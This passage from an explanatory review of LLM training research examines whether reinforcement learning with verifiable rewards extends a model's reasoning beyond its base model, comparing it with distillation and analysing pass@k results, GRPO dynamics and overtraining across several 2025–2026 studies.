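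Kim and colleagues also tested the content of the answers by training on them. When they fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct answers to the training problems, its accuracy on MATH500 barely rose, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on the RLVR-trained model's answers instead, accuracy reached 74.2%, close to the trained model's own 74.8%. They infer that RLVR produced good answers that were absent from the base model's distribution. The experiment does show that the trained model's answers are not just more of the base model's typical correct ones, but it can't show that such answers were absent from the base model. Kim's team used at most eight of the base model's correct answers per problem, and these would mostly be of the common kind. If the base model wrote a better kind of answer one time in a thousand, and RLVR made that kind common, the results would look the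 same.

### Distillation

RLVR can reinforce only answers the model produces itself, whereas distillation trains the student on the teacher's texts and so can raise the probability of solutions the student would never have written.

Yue's team compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, the RLVR-trained Oat-Zero, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k. The team concluded that distillation, unlike RLVR, introduces new reasoning patterns and can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

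One model's pass@k curve stays above another's at every k if its success rate is higher on the hard problems as well as the easy ones. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the 1.5B model of the same distilled family. Of the 18 MATH500 problems that the base model solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the distilled model solved all but two at least once. None of the 34 problems that the base model solved five to 16 times fell into a lower range after distillation. On AIME25, the distilled model solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model, whose score did not rise with 512 attempts.

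The comparison by Yue's team still reveals little about the two training methods themselves. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the student, and DeepSeek trained the student on some 800,000 of its answers. Oat-Zero learned only from its own attempts and whether each was right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, which may have produced some of the patterns it passed on. If so, the distilled model's success is partly due to reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues call the contrast "apples-to-oranges", because distillation gives the model new resources while RLVR uses what it already has.

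Kim and colleagues tried to separate the teacher's way of reasoning from its knowledge. They discarded every MATH training problem that the 1.5B base model failed in all 256 attempts, then fine-tuned the model on up to four correct answers per remaining problem from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%. With more attempts per problem, the base model caught up with and then overtook the distilled one, as it does with RLVR. The success rate fell to zero on seven of the 18 hardest solvable problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends coverage only when it adds new knowledge.

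"Knowledge" may not be the right word for the difference. The experiment's training set held at most 30,000 answers, against DeepSeek's 800,000, so quantity could explain part of the difference. A teacher's solution to a problem the student can already solve might also contain a theorem or trick the student didn't know. The experiment does establish that imitating a stronger model is not enough by itself to extend coverage.

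Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, from DeepMath-103K. They trained one with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. The dataset's solutions come from DeepSeek-R1, so the fine-tuning amounts to distillation. The table gives pass@256 in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | DAPO |
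|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME25 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC23 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

With one attempt, DAPO beat fine-tuning on Minerva (40.8% to 36.0%) and MATH500 (85.0% to 78.2%). With 256 attempts, it was behind on every benchmark except AIME24, where the two differed by one problem. On Minerva, fine-tuning gained 28 problems and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. These results are the best support so far for the contrast Yue's team drew, since neither the starting model nor the choice of problems can explain the difference. The teacher's solutions can still explain it, because DAPO training did not use them.

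In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and is trained on the teacher's token probabilities for them, so it learns from a stronger model but sees no text from outside its own distribution. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports pass@k for such students with up to 1,024 attempts. With Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, the student's pass@1 on AIME25 rose from 23.4% to 28.5%, but its pass@1,024 fell from 76.7% to 70.0%, although the teacher itself reached 93.3%. With JustRL-DS-1.5B as the teacher, pass@1 rose further, to 34.7%, and pass@1,024 fell to 73.3%. These drops are two problems and one problem out of 30, too few to show that coverage shrank. But neither student gained coverage, even though the Skywork teacher solved five more problems than the base model. This suggests that the advantage of ordinary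 distillation comes largely from solutions the student would not have written itself.

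## Why training might stay within the base model's reach, and tests of whether it can go further

Yue and coauthors build their explanation of the results on the fact that RLVR can reinforce only what the model itself writes.

### The authors' explanation

In an appendix to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and coauthors compare RLVR with the reinforcement learning behind programs for Go and Atari games, which can keep improving without an obvious ceiling. One difference is the number of possible moves. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds or thousands of times in a row. A model that began by writing random text would almost never reach a correct solution and earn a reward. RLVR therefore starts from a pretrained model, which is likely to write sensible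 text and so produces some correct solutions to reinforce.

Yue's team argue that pretraining also limits what the model can learn. The model samples its attempts from its own distribution, so nearly all of them follow lines of reasoning that pretraining made likely. An attempt that strays far from these is usually nonsense, so it gets no reward and becomes even less likely. The model rarely samples an unusual method that would have worked, so training mainly reinforces the familiar methods that do.

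GRPO adds another obstacle on the hardest problems, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out. Because GRPO compares the answers in a group with one another, it learns from a problem only when the group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves the problem with probability p, a group of G answers is mixed with probability

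1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With groups of 8, the chance that a group gives the model something to learn from is 99% at p = 0.5, about 8% at p = 0.01 and 0.08%, or about one group in 1,250, at p = 0.0001. The model never gets anything to learn from on problems where p is effectively zero, but it would have to learn to solve these problems to extend its coverage.

This is a good explanation of why coverage might fail to grow, but it doesn't by itself explain why coverage would shrink. The comparison with Go also leaves out a difference that may matter as much as the number of moves. When a Go program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so there is always a success to learn from, and the opponent gets stronger as the program improves. In RLVR on a fixed set of problems, the model can fail every attempt at a problem, and the problems don't get harder as it improves.

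Based on their diagnosis, Yue and coauthors call for better exploration, so that models try methods that pretraining made unlikely. They also want models to act repeatedly in an environment and revise their work after seeing the results, instead of submitting a single answer to a checker. They suggest that starting reinforcement learning from a distilled model might also help, but only as a temporary solution.

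### Small improvements that multiply

The main objection is that a model can learn to solve a long problem without ever solving it during training. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts (0.5^20), and would have only a 0.1% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

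Suppose the model trains on shorter problems made of the same kinds of step. It solves a three-step problem one time in eight, so about two thirds of its groups of 8 answers contain at least one correct answer that GRPO can reinforce. If this training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the 20-step problem, which was previously out of reach, 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

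Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this argument on freshly generated problems in four algebraic systems. In one of them, the model adds moves along a line, with distances written in base 7 and letters in place of digits. For example, forward "ad" (3) plus back "ef" (33) gives back "ec" (30). The team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems that chain two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which the team defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%. A model's success on a whole problem also correlated with the product of its success rates on the steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

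The experiment shows that practice on single steps carries over to chains, but it is weaker evidence that the chains had been out of reach, because 128 failures show only that the success rate was probably below 2.3%. In the team's own worked example, five steps with a 30% success rate each give 0.24% for the whole problem, which rises to 17% when each step reaches 70%. A model with a 0.24% success rate would fail 128 attempts in a row about three times out of four, but it would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. The problem would therefore count as within reach by the standard that Yue's team applied to AIME24.

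For problems of that length, the two teams disagree mostly about what to call the improvement. The disagreement would be about more than wording for the 20-step problem, because the base model would almost certainly fail in 1,024 attempts and the trained model would succeed within a few. If RLVR often had this effect on the usual benchmarks, the trained models' pass@k curves would stay above those of their base models, and in most of the tests by Yue's team they don't. One likely reason is that base models already solve most benchmark problems within 1,024 attempts, so few long chains are left to show a gain. Losses at single steps can also multiply over a chain, and Wang and colleagues found that training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had already mastered.

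### Tasks on which the base model fails

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, looked for a task that the base model could not do at all. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,700 mazes whose shortest route took one to five steps, then tested it on mazes of up to ten steps. The model received a picture of each maze and had to write the exact sequence of moves. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

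| Steps in the maze | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 100 |
| 4 | 17 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 41 |
| 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The six- and seven-step mazes were longer than any in the training set, so the model could not have memorised their routes. But unlike in RLVR with rewards of 0 and 1, the model earned partial credit for every correct move before its first mistake, so GRPO could learn even from a group of failed answers if some were better than others. The result suggests that a more informative reward can make learning possible when every answer in a group would otherwise score 0.

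The base model's score of zero is also suspiciously low. There are 4^5 = 1,024 sequences of five moves, so 1,024 random five-move sequences would include a solution to a given five-step maze with probability 0.63. A model that does so much worse than guessing probably has some systematic fault, such as writing routes that are too short. Training may have corrected that fault, whether or not it also taught the model to plan.

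Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, found a gain even when they rewarded only the final answer. In one of their two tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. The reward depended only on the number of activities, but each problem had a single best schedule, so they could check the schedule too. With 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model nearly always got the number right, which is easy to do by guessing, but it found the schedule for only 14% of the problems. After training, it found the schedule for 64%.

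Rewarding the final answer extended what the model could do on the first task, but it had a very different effect on their other task, finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. The model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and got no better at finding the sequence itself. Simple features of the list accounted for 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers but none of the variation in the untrained model's, so the model had apparently learned shortcuts for estimating the sequence's length.

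### More attempts and longer training

Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron was an early challenge to the claim that RLVR adds no coverage. Its developers reported that it solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had failed in 64 attempts. Yue's team replied on the web page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the starting model solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120.

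Sixty-four attempts are too few to show a limit, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 64 in a row 94% of the time. But 5,120 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer to an AIME problem, so the reply depends on the sample of correct reasoning that Yue's team published for each problem. The larger count by Wu and colleagues in *The Invisible Leash*, where AceReason-Nemotron-7B lost twice as many problems as it gained, is more informative than either side's four problems.

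Another objection is that the training runs were too short. The ProRL project argued in 2025 that most runs stop after a few hundred steps, before new strategies have had time to develop, and that prolonged training lets a model reach new kinds of solution (recounted in Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*).

Yao and colleagues propose a mechanism under which coverage would first shrink and later expand. They show that the expected change in a model's score for token v is proportional to

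π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

where π is a token's probability, A is its advantage, and the sum runs over all the other tokens u. Because of the π(v) at the front, a token that the model rarely samples hardly changes, however good it is. The team simulated a choice among a common option that earns a reward, a rare one that earns more, and a worthless one. At first the common option gained at the expense of the worthless one. Once it dominated, its reward became the average against which GRPO judged the others, and the rare, better option began to replace it.

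The later stage depends on the rare method earning a higher average reward than the familiar one. With rewards of 0 and 1, two methods that both give the right answer earn the same reward, and GRPO stops learning from a problem once every answer in the group is right. The mechanism could still work where the familiar method succeeds only sometimes and the rare one nearly always, but it would not help a model recover a rare method after a reliable one has taken over.

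The team's experiments also did not show ordinary GRPO reaching the later stage. They tested a variant that lowers the probability of below-average answers but never directly raises that of good ones. On AIME25, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its GRPO-trained version each solved 46.7% of the problems within 256 attempts. The variant solved 66.7%, a gain of six problems on a test where guessing helps. On AIME24, the variant and ordinary GRPO both solved 73.3%, compared with 66.7% for the base model.

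### Gains and losses during training

Longer training with ordinary methods has tended to reduce coverage, as it did in the 450-step GRPO run by Yue's team. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

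Their explanation gives a reason for coverage to shrink, which the argument about pretraining did not. If a model solves a problem once in 8 training attempts, its success rate is probably near 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. More training on that problem can therefore hardly improve pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the kinds of answer the model already prefers, which can put other problems out of reach. Most of the training has this effect, since most updates come from problems the model has already solved at least once.

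The team also tracked 265 problems from AIME25, Minerva and OlympiadBench that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two training passes, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once. After 20 passes it solved 38, but by then it failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. The team conclude that RLVR makes new problems solvable, but that the falling total number of solved problems hides this.

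The evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for the gains. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had only one success in 256 attempts, which could easily be luck. After 20 passes, three problems had gone from no successes to five or more, while 32 had gone from five or more to none. Chance alone should produce about as many large gains as large losses.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group and all eight had failed. The team instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which made the failed attempts less likely and left more probability for other answers. Groups with no correct answers are therefore an obstacle for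 GRPO's scoring method, not for reinforcement learning in general.

They developed this into a method that gives most weight to problems the model seldom solves. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved three more AIME25 problems than the base model. It matched the base model's 78.5% on OlympiadBench and was nearly level with it on Minerva. Training with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, lowered the OlympiadBench score to 68.7%, so the method is better at preventing losses than at adding coverage.

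Cai and colleagues used a teacher to get around all-zero groups. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find its limit. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or beyond that limit, and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Together, the base models had 538 failures at 256 attempts. The new training turned 226 of these into successes and added 38 new failures.

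These are the largest gains on standard mathematics benchmarks in any of the expansion studies, but the method is partly distillation, and no model in the comparison received only the fine-tuning. Some starting scores are also strange. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a much stronger reasoning model, solved only 78.2% of MATH500 in 256 attempts per problem, compared with 94.1% for plain Qwen2.5-7B. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem may have lowered its score, and training that fixed such a problem would look like an expansion of reasoning.

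### Scale, and what follows for forecasts

None of these attempts to extend a model's reach used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The closest thing to a frontier test is still the comparison of Magistral Medium with its base model, in which the two curves converged on tests of 30 problems. Yue and coauthors accept that scale could change the outcome, and we can't predict from experiments on small models what ten or a thousand times Magistral's training would do. More computing power would let a model find rarer successes and practise on a wider range of problems, but it would also allow more of the overtraining that reduces coverage.

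By late 2026, AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics. They could not have copied those solutions from their training text, so any limit that pretraining sets does not confine a system to known results. But the claim by Yue's team is about how a model changes with reinforcement learning, and these solutions don't isolate that change. The decisive ideas might have come from pretraining, from reinforcement learning or from searching through a great many attempts. To find out, someone would have to give the system's base model the same problem and the same number of attempts.

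The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress. If the base model sets the limit, gains from reinforcement learning should slow as the trained model's success rate on a first attempt approaches the base model's success rate over many attempts. Further progress would then depend on better pretraining or new training methods. Even with that limit, there would be plenty of room for improvement, because the sampling efficiency gap on the Omni-MATH test set is more than 40 points. But if practice on short problems makes long ones solvable, as in the 20-step example, the limit rises during training, and the base model's pass@k is a poor guide to how far training can go.
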